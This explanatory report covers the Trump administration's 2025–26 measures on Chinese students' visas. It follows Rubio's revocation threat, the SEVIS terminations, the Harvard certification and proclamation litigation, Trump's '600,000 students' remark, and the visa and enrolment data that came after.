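# The Trump administration's 2025 fight over visas for Chinese students and researchers

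## The May 2025 announcement and the visa system it acted on

On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, issued a two-sentence announcement titled "New Visa Policies Put America First, Not China". He said that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, "including" any who had links to the Communist Party or were "studying in critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from mainland China and Hong Kong. Less than a week earlier the administration had tried to stop Harvard University from enrolling any foreign students. Within weeks of Rubio's announcement, President Donald Trump was saying that Chinese students were welcome.

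The word "including" made students with Party connections and students in critical fields examples, so on a plain reading the threat covered every Chinese student in the country. Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025), published the same evening, noted that the department had not specified whether it meant all of them. A reporter asked Tammy Bruce, the department's spokeswoman, about this at the U.S. State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2025) on 29 May. Bruce answered that everyone on a visa should expect continuing checks, and that if everything was fine, "terrific". She also said visas would be revoked "as warranted", a condition that Rubio's text did not include. When another reporter asked what kind of Party affiliation would lead to a student losing a visa, she declined to answer because the department does not discuss its vetting methods.

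Bruce was no more specific about "critical fields". She said the phrase had to do with national security and prosperity and "could mean many things", and that the officials deciding cases would settle its meaning. Journalists guessed at which fields it covered. An NPR report on Michigan Public (2025) suggested semiconductor engineering and aerospace. NBC News, cited in Campus Safety's *Marco Rubio Announces Crackdown on Chinese Student Visas*, pointed to biotechnology, quantum computing and artificial intelligence as areas where each country worries about the other's advances. Neither Rubio's statement nor Bruce's explanation mentioned AI.

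The group at risk was large. The United States had 277,398 Chinese students in the academic year 2023/24, the newest figure available when Rubio spoke, according to Open Doors' *Student Mobility Facts and Figures 2024* (2024), which draws on an annual survey of foreign students in the country. Open Doors' *2024 Fast Facts* (2024) gives a total of 1,126,690 foreign students, so about one in four was Chinese. Open Doors includes graduates on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in their field, mostly after they finish their degrees. The Chinese total had already fallen by a quarter from its 2019/20 peak of 372,532, and India had overtaken China as the largest source of foreign students in 2023, as Ambrose noted in *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students* (2025).

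### Visas, legal status and SEVP certification

Two departments share control over foreign students, and DHS decides which schools may enrol them. To do so, a school must have certification from the Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), part of the DHS agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's *Student and Exchange Visitor Program* describes SEVIS, the database in which the government keeps a record of each certified school, foreign student and exchange visitor.

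A student admitted to a certified school applies for a visa at a US embassy or consulate. The F-1 visa is for full-time academic study, and the J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, including many visiting researchers. A State Department consular officer normally interviews the applicant and then issues or refuses the visa. A visa only allows its holder to travel to a US port of entry and ask to come in, as the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains. A DHS officer at the border decides whether to admit them.

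Visa revocation is the State Department's cancellation of a visa already issued. Federal law allows the Secretary of State or a consular officer to revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion. Courts can review the decision only when it is the sole ground for deporting someone. Rubio therefore needed no new law to act on his first sentence, but he had to run the campaign from Washington. The department's manual forbids consular officers to revoke the visas of students and other temporary visitors who are already in the country, except for drink-driving.

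A visa is an entry document, so a student who loses one while in the country does not automatically lose the right to stay and can in principle continue studying. A student who goes home for the summer, however, will probably need a new visa to return. Ending a student's legal status inside the country is a separate decision made by DHS. Because a revoked visa makes its holder deportable, ICE can begin removal proceedings in immigration court. DHS can also end student status by terminating the student's SEVIS record, a decision that an immigration judge has no power to review.

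Officials have sometimes confused having a valid visa with being in the country legally. In March 2025 Rubio wrongly suggested that anyone with a revoked visa was no longer in the country legally, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. He was answering a question about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion piece on Gaza for the student newspaper. The State Department revoked her F-1 visa, and plain-clothes agents then seized her on the street. She spent about two months in detention. In February 2026 an immigration judge ruled that the government had no grounds to deport her.

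### Earlier restrictions on Chinese students and researchers

The Trump administration already had a visa rule aimed at Chinese scientists. Trump (2020), in *Proclamation 10043*, suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers on F or J visas if they had ties to a Chinese body that supports the country's "military-civil fusion strategy". Trump defined that strategy as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to military use. The rule covered current funding and past or present employment, study or research. He exempted undergraduates and anyone in a field that would not contribute to the strategy. He also told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who met the same criteria.

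CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* collects press reports from the time, which estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 students were likely to be affected. By 8 September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to a spokeswoman quoted in The Express Tribune. She called the people affected "a small subset" of the Chinese who came to study and do research. Consular officers refused a further 1,964 visas on the same ground in fiscal year 2021, and 47 applicants later overcame the refusal, according to figures in The PIE News, a trade publication on international education. VOA reported that the refusals equaled about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students that year. The proclamation thus led to around 3,000 known revocations and refusals, not counting later years.

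President Joe Biden left the proclamation in place, so Rubio could already block or expel many of the graduate researchers who most worried security officials. His 2025 announcement went further by covering undergraduates and making Party connections a ground for revocation. It also made the subject of study a ground in itself, regardless of the student's previous institution.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of criminal prosecutions, began in 2018 with the stated purpose of countering economic espionage. According to Time, it led to charges against more than two dozen academics. Several of the best-known cases involved undisclosed ties to China. VOA reported that Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was sentenced in 2023 for lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme and failing to report income from a university in Wuhan. The Justice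 Department had already ended the initiative in February 2022, conceding that it had fed a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent.

The mass termination of student records in April 2025 was not specific to China, but it bears more directly on what Rubio's threat meant in practice. In mid-March DHS began checking the records of some 1.3 million foreign students against a national crime database, which covers many kinds of contact with the police, including dropped charges and reports by crime victims. A senior DHS official later described the operation in court testimony summarised by AIP. The search produced about 16,000 matches, of which about 6,400 remained after staff removed the false ones. DHS passed the results to the State Department, which revoked about 3,000 visas. The State Department then sent DHS lists of those students and of others whose visas had already expired,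 with directions to terminate their SEVIS records.

By 10 April DHS had terminated more than 4,700 SEVIS records, in many cases without telling the student or the school. One student who sued had only a speeding ticket against him, which he had disclosed in his visa application. NAFSA, the association of international educators, saw no clear pattern by nationality in the reports it gathered, according to a notice from UNLV (2025). More than 100 lawsuits followed, according to Time. On 25 April, hours before ICE officials were due to testify under oath, the government restored the records but not the revoked visas.

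The next day DHS (2025) issued new guidance allowing SEVP to terminate a student's record solely because the State Department had revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. Losing a visa could now more easily lead to losing legal status. A court order of 22 May protected people whose records DHS had already terminated, but it would not clearly have covered a Chinese student whose visa Rubio revoked in June. Universities are challenging the guidance in court, arguing that it unlawfully rewrites DHS's own regulations. AIP reported that DHS had not resumed mass terminations as of March 2026.

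### Washington's defence and Beijing's protest

The State Department defended the policy chiefly as a response to theft. An official told Axios that China had "exploited our visa system for decades" and that many of its students had come solely to steal intellectual property for Beijing. The next day, Bruce said the United States would not tolerate the Party's use of American universities to build up its military, gather intelligence or silence its critics. She also said a visa was a privilege that the government could keep under review.

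A reporter asked whether the United States risked losing students to competitors, noting that Hong Kong was offering a fast track to doctoral students from Harvard. Bruce replied that people came for the opportunities and the excellence of the schools, then complained about occupied libraries and "political indoctrination". Those complaints were about campus protest and had little to do with Chinese espionage. She did not make clear how far the department saw protest and espionage as one problem.

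Beijing protested on the same day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 29, 2025* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao called the decision "fully unjustified" and said that China had complained formally to Washington. She said the United States was using ideology and national security as a pretext, and that the policy harmed the lawful rights of Chinese students and disrupted exchanges between the two peoples. She also called it discriminatory, and said it exposed American hypocrisy about openness and would damage the country's reputation. A Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would retaliate, and later whether the dispute might affect trade talks. Mao announced no countermeasure and said only that China hoped for "sound, steady and sustainable" relations.

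### The interview pause, the new vetting and the missing figures

Chinese applicants also faced an obstacle that applied to every nationality. On 27 May, the day before Rubio's statement, the State Department sent a cable telling embassies and consulates worldwide to stop scheduling new visa interviews for students and exchange visitors while it prepared new rules on social media checks. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Mao objected to this measure too, urging Washington on 28 May to protect the rights of all international students. Bruce confirmed that the leaked cable was accurate. She advised students to submit their applications anyway and keep checking for open slots, and said she would not recommend this if the wait were going to be "weeks or months".

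The pause lasted about three weeks. The administration lifted it in June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and on 18 June the State Department announced the new vetting. Since 2019, visa applicants had been required to list their social media accounts (Fortune, 2025). Student and exchange applicants now also had to set every profile to "public" so that officials could read it. The pause and this rule applied to all nationalities, so neither is evidence that the department had carried out its threat against Chinese students.

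Those students seem never to have received specific instructions. The University of Rochester's *Current and Incoming Students from China* warned that the State Department had given no timeline, no explanation of how revocation would work and no criteria for critical fields. Duke University's *U.S. State Department Announcement* told current students that they didn't need to do anything for the moment. More than a year later, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students and scrutiny of future visa* still listed Rubio's original statement as the only document. The department may have sent private instructions to its consulates, but it appears to have published no definition of "critical fields".

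The State Department also has not published a count of the Chinese students who lost their visas. Bruce told reporters on 29 May that the department does not release revocation numbers, and she urged caution about the figure of 1,000 from Trump's first term, which a department spokeswoman had supplied in 2020. The department later released totals, but only for all nationalities combined. In August 2025 it said that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. About 4,000 of these were revoked for alleged crimes, 200 to 300 for alleged support for terrorism, and the rest for overstaying, according to *Trump administration revokes over 6,000 student visas* (Samson, 2025). By January 2026 the department had revoked 8,000 student visas, out of more than 100,000 visas of every kind, according to *US revoked over 100,000 visas in 2025* (The PIE News, 2026).

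None of the stated reasons is a Party connection or a field of study. The totals also count visas revoked before Rubio spoke, presumably including the roughly 3,000 from the spring database search. Subtracting those leaves about 5,000 student visas revoked in the rest of 2025, across all countries. Even if all 5,000 had belonged to Chinese students, which the stated reasons make very unlikely, the department would have revoked the visas of fewer than 2% of the Chinese students in the United States.

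## The attempt to bar Harvard from enrolling foreign students

Rubio made his announcement during a fight between the administration and Harvard in which China was only one of several complaints. On 22 May 2025, six days before the announcement, DHS revoked Harvard's SEVP certification. On 4 June Trump issued a proclamation barring new foreign students from entering the country to study at Harvard. A federal judge blocked each measure within a day, and Harvard has continued to enroll foreign students.

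More than 5,000 of Harvard's roughly 24,000 students held F-1 visas, according to Harvard University's *Complaint* (2025), the filing that opened its lawsuit. Several hundred more people held J-1 visas, and about 2,000 recent graduates were working around the country on OPT under Harvard's sponsorship. Harvard put the international share of its student body at more than a quarter. Both measures applied to every nationality, and Trump's proclamation did not specify how many of these students were Chinese.

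### From the records demand to the proclamation

Allison Burroughs, the federal district judge in Boston, set out the history of the case in her ruling of 23 June, *Memorandum and Order* (2025). After campus protests over the war in Gaza, a federal task force on antisemitism began investigating Harvard and other universities. On 11 April the administration sent Harvard a list of conditions for keeping its federal money, including outside audits of "viewpoint diversity" in every department, an end to diversity programmes, and admissions rules that would keep out foreign students hostile to American values. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, publicly refused on 14 April. Within hours the administration froze research funding, and a legal fight over that money took place at the same time as the one over students.

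Two days later Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, demanded eight categories of information on every Harvard student with a visa, including any known crimes, violence or threats. Harvard had ten business days to reply. The Department of Homeland Security (2025) warned in the demand that it would treat a failure to comply as a "voluntary withdrawal" from the student visa programme, with no appeal. Harvard sent records on 30 April and announced in the Harvard International Office's *Update on International Students* (2025) that it did not want to withdraw. DHS called the records incomplete and on 7 May asked again for four of the eight categories. Harvard sent more a week later.

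On 22 May Noem revoked the certification with immediate effect. She called Harvard's answers "insufficient" but, according to the university, cited no regulation that it had broken. She also claimed to end Harvard's right to host visitors under the J-1 programme, which the State Department runs. Most of Harvard's foreign students would have had to transfer or lose their legal status, days before many were due to graduate. Noem wrote that she meant to "send a clear signal to Harvard and all universities" that the administration would root out anti-Americanism and antisemitism.

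Harvard sued the next day. Within hours, Burroughs blocked the revocation in her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), dated 23 May. On 28 May, the day of Rubio's announcement, DHS began the procedure it had skipped and sent Harvard a formal notice of intent to withdraw its certification. The notice gave the university 30 days to respond. As Reuters noted in *Trump gives Harvard 30 days to contest end of international student enrollment* (2025), this was a retreat from immediate revocation. At a hearing on 29 May, government lawyers promised not to enforce the revocation while the procedure ran. They still opposed a broad injunction, saying "there might be other legal avenues" for the government to consider.

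Trump took one of them six days later. In *Enhancing National Security by Addressing Risks at Harvard University* (2025), he suspended for six months the entry of foreigners coming to start a course or exchange programme at Harvard. Those going to other American universities could enter as before. He also told Rubio to consider revoking the visas of students already at Harvard. Trump avoided the certification procedure by relying on a section of immigration law that lets a president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whose arrival would be detrimental to the country's interests. Harvard International Office's *Statement on President Trump's June 4 Proclamation* (2025) called the proclamation "yet another illegal retaliatory step". On 5 June Harvard extended its lawsuit to cover the proclamation, which Burroughs (2025) blocked the same day.

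### What the government alleged about China

DHS listed three grounds for withdrawal in its notice of 28 May: missing records, antisemitism on campus and ties to China. It said that any one of them was enough, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Trump said that Harvard had reported misconduct by only three students and that the data were too poor for DHS to use. Harvard answered that it had handed over the records the regulations required and that Noem had asked for far more. As evidence of antisemitism, DHS cited an internal Harvard report in which many Jewish students described discrimination or bias. Harvard acknowledged problems and said it was addressing them, but maintained that the government was punishing it for refusing to give up control of admissions and teaching. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restricts Foreign Student Visas at Harvard University*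 (2025), mentioned antisemitism, but the proclamation it accompanied did not.

DHS's most specific allegation about China was that Harvard had provided training, as recently as 2024, to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned paramilitary organisation in the country's far west. The US Treasury had sanctioned the Corps in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. As evidence, DHS linked to a Fox News story, according to Little Apple Post (2025), and the story relied on a letter by House Republicans. This was apparently the letter that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) had sent to Garber on 19 May, alleging that Harvard had served members of the Corps several times after the sanctions began. The lawmakers gave Harvard until 2 June to produce documents and testimony (Gifford and Yang, 2025), but DHS acted on the allegation eleven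 days before that deadline.

If the dates are right, Harvard may have a serious problem, since American institutions generally may not provide services to an organisation under sanctions. In a letter published by his office on 16 May, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, asked the State and Treasury departments to investigate whether Harvard had done so (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). But a breach of sanctions would be the university's own offence, and would not show that its foreign students were dangerous or that it had kept poor records on them.

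Trump repeated the allegation in his proclamation. Citing the same House inquiry, he also said Harvard researchers had worked with people based in China on research that could advance the country's military modernisation. He wrote that Harvard had received more than $150 million from China over ten years and had trained the paramilitaries "in exchange", but he gave no evidence linking the money to the training. DHS separately accused Harvard faculty of working with academics in China on projects funded by an Iranian government agent.

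The White House's claims about the Communist Party were vaguer. It said the Party had sent thousands of officials to study in the United States and that Harvard was its top "party school" abroad, a reference to the academies where the Party trains its officials. The fact sheet also mentioned that Xi Jinping's daughter had been a Harvard undergraduate in the early 2010s. Trump cited the FBI's general warnings that foreign adversaries use American universities to steal research, but neither he nor the White House identified a Chinese student who had stolen research at Harvard.

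Harvard's lawyers concentrated on free speech and procedure, and their case did not depend on disproving any of these allegations. Burroughs did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Burroughs' rulings

The revocation was the easier measure to block because Noem had skipped steps that federal regulations require. Under DHS's rules, before officials can withdraw a school's certification outside the review held every two years, they must find that the school has broken the rules or no longer qualifies. They must then send it a notice and give it 30 days to reply, submit evidence and request an interview. The State Department must also give J-1 sponsors 30 days' notice.

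On 20 June Burroughs issued an *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), which blocked the revocation for as long as the case lasted. She gave the government 72 hours to tell its consulates and border posts to disregard the revocation. She adopted the government's draft, the more limited of two, and left DHS free to continue with the ordinary procedure, as Harvard International Office's *Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against Revocation of Harvard's SEVP Certification* told students. The order expressly allowed DHS to proceed with the notice of intent, although The Harvard Crimson's *Government Lawyer Says Trump Likely to Reissue Ban on Harvard's International Students* (2026) later reported that she had blocked the notice as well.

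The proclamation raised a harder question, because courts give presidents wide latitude over who enters the country. The government relied on *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on travellers from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. Burroughs accepted that the ruling gave Trump broad discretion and that she could not demand detailed proof of his reasons, but she found the Harvard ban different in kind. In 2018 the government said it could not properly vet people from the listed countries, whereas nobody disputed that it could vet Harvard's students. The earlier ban was also based on nationality, while students barred in June 2025 could enter by choosing another university. That made it hard to see how their entry was the danger.

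Burroughs added that no president had ever used this power to change the behaviour of an institution inside the United States. She was "skeptical" that the law allowed it but did not base her decision on that point. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. United States Department of Homeland Security* overstates the ruling when it reports that she found Trump had exceeded his authority under immigration law.

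Burroughs based the injunction on the First Amendment instead. To show retaliation, Harvard had to prove that it had engaged in protected conduct, that the government had then acted against it in a way that would deter an ordinary person, and that the conduct was at least part of the government's motive. She held that the First Amendment protected Garber's public statements and a university's control over its teaching and admissions. Losing foreign students was plainly a serious penalty, so the only real dispute was over motive.

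The government argued that seven weeks separated Harvard's refusal from the proclamation, and that different agencies had taken the actions against the university. Burroughs replied that hardly a day in those weeks had passed without some attack on Harvard, including six social media posts by Trump. On 28 May the White House had called in officials from nearly a dozen agencies to think of further measures. Education Secretary Linda McMahon had said of Harvard in an interview, "They've taken a very hard line, so we took a hard line back." Harvard also quoted a White House spokesman's complaint that it had "decided to litigate" as evidence that the administration was punishing it for suing. Burroughs did not accept this, because the spokesman was talking about Harvard's appearances on television news.

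She still found that Harvard would probably succeed in showing that the administration was punishing it for its lawsuits, largely because Trump issued the proclamation the evening before the two sides were due to file a proposed injunction against the revocation. She also found that Harvard was likely to show that the administration was discriminating against it for its perceived political views.

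Burroughs rejected the China allegations for a different reason. Even under the lenient test from the 2018 case, a ban must have some rational connection to the reasons given for it. Trump had cited the Xinjiang paramilitaries and military research, but he had barred every foreign student, not just members of the Corps or even just Chinese students. Burroughs called this a "textbook example" of a measure too broad for its stated purpose. She applied the same reasoning to Trump's complaint about students from "non-egalitarian" nations, who could still study anywhere else. Trump had also cited no evidence that foreign students were responsible for the rise in crime he described at Harvard.

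This part of the ruling leaves room for a narrower policy. A measure like Trump's 2020 proclamation, which depends on a researcher's own ties to military-linked bodies, would fit the China allegations far better than a ban on Harvard's students from Canada or Israel. Burroughs' findings are also provisional, because she granted a preliminary injunction. She decided only that Harvard would probably win, and her conclusions would not bind the court at a trial.

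### The appeal and the new investigations

The government appealed against the 23 June ruling on 27 June, according to the court docket, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary gives the date as 1 July. The proclamation expired in December 2025 without having taken effect, and Trump did not renew it. In September 2026 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, asked whether it still had anything to decide.

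Both sides wanted a ruling when the court heard the case on 6 October. Tiberius Davis, for the Justice Department, told the judges that people at the White House had said Trump would probably reissue the ban if the court lifted the injunction. He urged them at the very least to cancel Burroughs' order. Paul Clement, for Harvard, said a new proclamation could come within a week of a dismissal and put the university "back to square zero", as Harvard Magazine's *Appeals Court Hears Arguments Over International Student Ban* (2026) reported. The judges suggested that a new proclamation might simply be a new case.

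On the substance, Davis argued that the government could not trust Harvard to monitor and discipline its foreign students. Clement replied that Harvard had supplied every record it had to keep, and that if DHS disagreed, it could use the certification procedure, which would let the university respond. Judge Gustavo Gelpí asked why a measure against antisemitism should keep Israeli and Jewish students out of Harvard. Davis said Trump could make exceptions for them later, according to The Harvard Crimson. The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

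The administration has also opened inquiries that do not depend on the appeal. In July 2025 DHS subpoenaed Harvard's records on foreign students, and the State Department began investigating the university's J-1 programme without alleging any specific misconduct. Two days after the appeal hearing, Vice President JD Vance announced another J-1 investigation, covering Harvard and eight other universities, including MIT and Stanford. The Labor Department's inspector general has subpoenaed all nine, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Vance Announces Investigation Into Harvard, Eight Other Universities Over Alleged Visa Fraud* (2026).

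The subpoenas cover foreign influence and foreign money, but Vance publicly accused the universities of using visiting researchers to undercut Americans' wages. He said the universities employed J-1 visa holders on federally funded research at a rate of roughly 61%, against a national average of 38%, but did not explain the calculation. Harvard confirmed that it had received its subpoena and was reviewing it. The university now sponsors visas for more than 10,000 foreign students and scholars. A general four-year limit on student stays would also have applied to them, but another Boston judge struck it down in November, as Connolly and Rose (2026) reported in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*.

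## Trump's welcome to 600,000 Chinese students and what happened to visas

Trump began publicly welcoming Chinese students while his lawyers were still defending the Harvard ban. On 11 June 2025, two weeks after Rubio's announcement, he posted the outline of a trade deal with China on social media. China would supply magnets and rare earths, and in return the United States would provide "what was agreed to, including Chinese students using our colleges and universities", which, Trump added, had "always been good with me!" He gave no details and said that he and Xi Jinping still had to approve the deal. The State Department did not reply when a reporter asked whether Rubio's announcement still applied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas* (2025).

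By then, Washington was trading access to American colleges for minerals. China's foreign ministry said Trump had also told Xi in a phone call that month that the United States "loves to have Chinese students". But he did not withdraw Rubio's threat, and he also said in June that "you have to watch" students from China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Laura Ingraham Presses Trump On Allowing Flood Of Chinese Students Into US*.

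### The 600,000 figure

On 25 August, during a visit by South Korea's president, a reporter asked Trump whether he would meet Xi. Trump talked about tariffs, then turned to students. "We are going to allow it," he said. "It's very important - 600,000 students." The Associated Press (2025) pointed out that this was more than twice the number of Chinese students in the country, and that neither the White House nor the State Department had explained it.

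Trump defended the remark at a Cabinet meeting the next day, sitting beside Rubio, who had promised three months earlier to revoke Chinese students' visas. Trump said he was "honored" to have the students, that officials checked who was coming, and that it was "very insulting" to tell a country its students could not come. According to BUILA, an association of British university recruiters, he also said that he and Rubio were "in the same position".

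In a 28 August statement quoted in Fox News' *White House clarifies Chinese student visa announcement*, a White House official said Trump "isn't proposing an increase in student visas for Chinese students". The official said the 600,000 referred to "two years' worth of visas" and was "simply a continuation of existing policy". Lora Ries of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that this made no sense because students come for four-year degrees.

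More importantly, 600,000 is far too high for a count of visas. The State Department issued 61,075 F-1 visas to Chinese nationals from May through August 2024, usually the busiest months. Even at that pace year-round, it would have issued only about 366,000 in two years. J-1 visas would add to the total, but hardly enough to reach 600,000.

Trump somewhat clarified the 600,000 figure in an interview with the Daily Caller, a conservative website, published on 31 August. He said China had "probably 300,000" students in the country and "600 is over two years", according to Mediaite's *Trump Triples Down on Allowing 600,000 Chinese Students Into US*. He seems to have reached 600,000 by rounding up the number of Chinese students already enrolled and counting it twice. If so, he was promising to leave enrolment roughly where it was. He also insisted that he wanted nothing in return for admitting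 them, although in June he had listed their access as part of what the United States would provide under the trade deal.

Beijing welcomed the remark but asked for better treatment of the students already coming. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 27 August that China hoped the United States would act on Trump's commitment and stop "groundlessly harassing, interrogating or repatriating" Chinese students, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2025* (2025). On the day of Trump's remark, the Chinese embassy in Washington had told students to avoid Houston's main airport, alleging that border officers there had interrogated several students and held at least one for more than 80 hours before sending the student home.

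### The dispute over places and tuition

Many of Trump's supporters assumed the 600,000 would be new arrivals. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, asked why the country was letting Chinese students "replace our American student's opportunities". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said there should be no foreign students "for the moment". Axios' *MAGA rages over Trump's Chinese students announcement* reported that he wanted any who did come to leave within 30 days of graduating. The far-right activist Laura Loomer also opposed admitting the 600,000 students.

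Bannon objected to foreign students in general. Others were China hawks, who want tighter limits on China's access to American technology, universities and markets. Christopher Rufo, an activist who had helped shape the administration's campaign against universities, called for fewer Chinese visas, "especially for students with political connections to the CCP". Rubio had announced much the same policy in May, so Rufo was asking Trump to stick to it.

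Laura Ingraham, a Fox News host who usually supports Trump, told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on the evening of 25 August, "Those are 600,000 spots that American kids won't get." Lutnick defended the policy as "a rational economic view". He said that without the Chinese students, Americans would move up to stronger universities and the weakest 15% of institutions would have to close. When Ingraham asked why the administration wanted to help Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley, Lutnick talked about work visas, according to Mediaite's *Laura Ingraham Lost for Words Over Why Trump Is So 'Pro-Chinese Student'*.

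Lutnick had conceded part of her case. If Americans would move up to better colleges once the Chinese students left, then Chinese students must be occupying places that some Americans want. He argued that weaker colleges survive because those Americans enrol there instead. Greene accepted his prediction but said that colleges which needed Chinese students to stay open "should fail anyways". An opinion piece in The College Fix, a conservative site about universities, objected that Chinese students are concentrated at elite universities, which have plenty of American applicants. This answers the claim that struggling colleges depend on Chinese students' fees, but not Lutnick's argument that those colleges would be harmed by losing American students.

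Trump and Ingraham argued about it again in an interview broadcast on 10 November, shortly after he met Xi in South Korea. She asked how the policy could be "pro-MAGA" (Make America Great Again, his political movement). "It's not that I want them, but I view it as a business," Trump said, according to Fox News. He warned that halving foreign enrolment would put half the country's colleges out of business. He also said that most foreign students "pay more than double" and that the country took in "trillions of dollars" from them, according to The PIE News' *Trump defends Chinese students in the US* (2025). When Ingraham persisted, he told her that "MAGA was my idea".

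Both sides exaggerated. The Institute of International Education, which produces Open Doors, counted 74,594 Chinese undergraduates in 2025/26 (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*). That is about an eighth of the "600,000 spots" for "American kids". There were also 114,043 Chinese graduate students and 61,545 Chinese students on OPT, most of whom had already graduated and no longer took up a place.

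Trump's predictions are no more reliable. Foreign students make up 6% of the American student population, so halving their number would remove about 3% of students. It is hard to see how that would close half the colleges, or how losing the Chinese students, a little over 1% of the total, would close 15% of them, a figure for which Lutnick gave no source. Foreign students contributed nearly $56 billion to the American economy in 2025, not "trillions".

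The claim that foreign students subsidise Americans is strongest for undergraduates at public universities, which charge their own state's residents much less than everyone else. A foreign undergraduate there can pay more than double what a resident pays. Private universities generally set the same price for Americans and foreigners. Doctoral students seldom bring in fees, because American universities usually waive their tuition and pay them a stipend.

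Whether foreign students displace Americans also depends on the university. If a selective college has a fixed number of undergraduate places, admitting a foreign student means turning away someone else, who may well be American. But a public university can spend the extra fees from foreign students on more teaching and admit more students, both foreign and American. National totals cannot show which happens more often. Ingraham is therefore most likely to be right about the sought-after universities she named, and Trump about public universities that are short of money and have room to grow.

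### Visas and enrolment since 2025

While Trump was welcoming Chinese students, his government was issuing them far fewer visas. The most quoted figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, a Washington think tank that favours lower immigration. George Fishman, its senior legal fellow, compared the F-1 visas issued between May and August of each year, when most new students apply. Chinese nationals received 40,034 in those months of 2025, down about a third from 61,075 in the same months of 2024. The College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026) puts the 2025 figure 46% below the average of 73,853 for 2017–19 and 2021–24. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) mistakenly compares the 2025 figure with 2017 alone when it cites the 46% drop.

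Fishman approves of the decline and wants fewer foreign students admitted, but a separate analysis of the State Department's data supports his numbers. That analysis, published by BUILA, also found a fall of about a third for China that summer. The drop for all of 2025 was smaller, at 28%, according to Inside Higher Ed figures cited in *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026). The summer was probably worse because the State Department had stopped scheduling visa interviews for about three weeks just as the busy season began.

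Rubio's threat is unlikely to be the main cause, because visas for Indian students, whom he had not threatened, fell by 56.6% in 2025, twice the Chinese rate. Visas for all countries fell by 23%. In July 2025, arrivals on student visas were down 26% from China, 46% from India and 28% overall, according to Bloomberg Law's *America First Policies Drive Plunge in Student Arrivals to US* (2025). The threat may still have deterred some Chinese students from applying, which would help explain why their visas fell slightly more than average. But most of the decline seems to have resulted from measures that applied to everyone.

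Enrolment has fallen much more slowly than visas. Open Doors counted 254,458 Chinese students in 2025/26, 4% fewer than the 265,919 of the year before, according to Asian Hospitality. Graduate and undergraduate numbers each fell by 5%, while the number on OPT fell by 1%. The latest drop is not unusual compared with the earlier figures.

| Academic year | Chinese students | Change on previous year |
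|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 (peak) | 372,532 | |
| 2022/23 | 289,526 | |
| 2023/24 | 277,398 | −12,128 (−4.2%) |
| 2024/25 | 265,919 | −11,479 (−4.1%) |
| 2025/26 | 254,458 | −11,461 (−4.3%) |

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by about 118,000 since its peak, and about 90% of that fall came before the 2025/26 academic year. Most of the students in the 2024/25 count had enrolled before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The pandemic started the decline, and experts told the Associated Press they expected it to continue because of poor relations between the two governments and China's shrinking population. Chinese students also have better choices at home. Gaurav Khanna, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that China began a campaign to build universities around 2000 and doubled their number within about a decade.

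But the 2025/26 total may understate the effect of Trump's policies, because most of the students in it had arrived in earlier years and needed no new visa. The number of new foreign students, from all countries, fell by 18% that year. It fell by another 15% in autumn 2026, according to a survey of more than 800 institutions reported in *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* (Gibson, 2026). If the number of new Chinese students has fallen similarly, the total will fall faster as the larger, older classes graduate.

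### The four-year limit and the OPT fee

In August 2025, within days of the 600,000 remark, DHS proposed ending duration of status, the long-standing rule that lets foreign students stay while they are properly enrolled. Trump's first administration had proposed a similar change in 2020, and the Biden administration dropped it. DHS announced the final version on 16 July 2026. It would have admitted students and exchange visitors of every nationality for at most four years, and they would have had to ask the government for an extension to stay longer. It would also have barred them from changing their field of study or taking a second degree at the same level.

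The limit would have been hardest on doctoral students, since most American PhDs take five years or more. Garber, Harvard's president, called the rule "odd" for that reason. A Chinese student planning a doctorate in computer science said the rule left him facing a dilemma (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). He would have had to start a degree without knowing whether the government would let him finish it.

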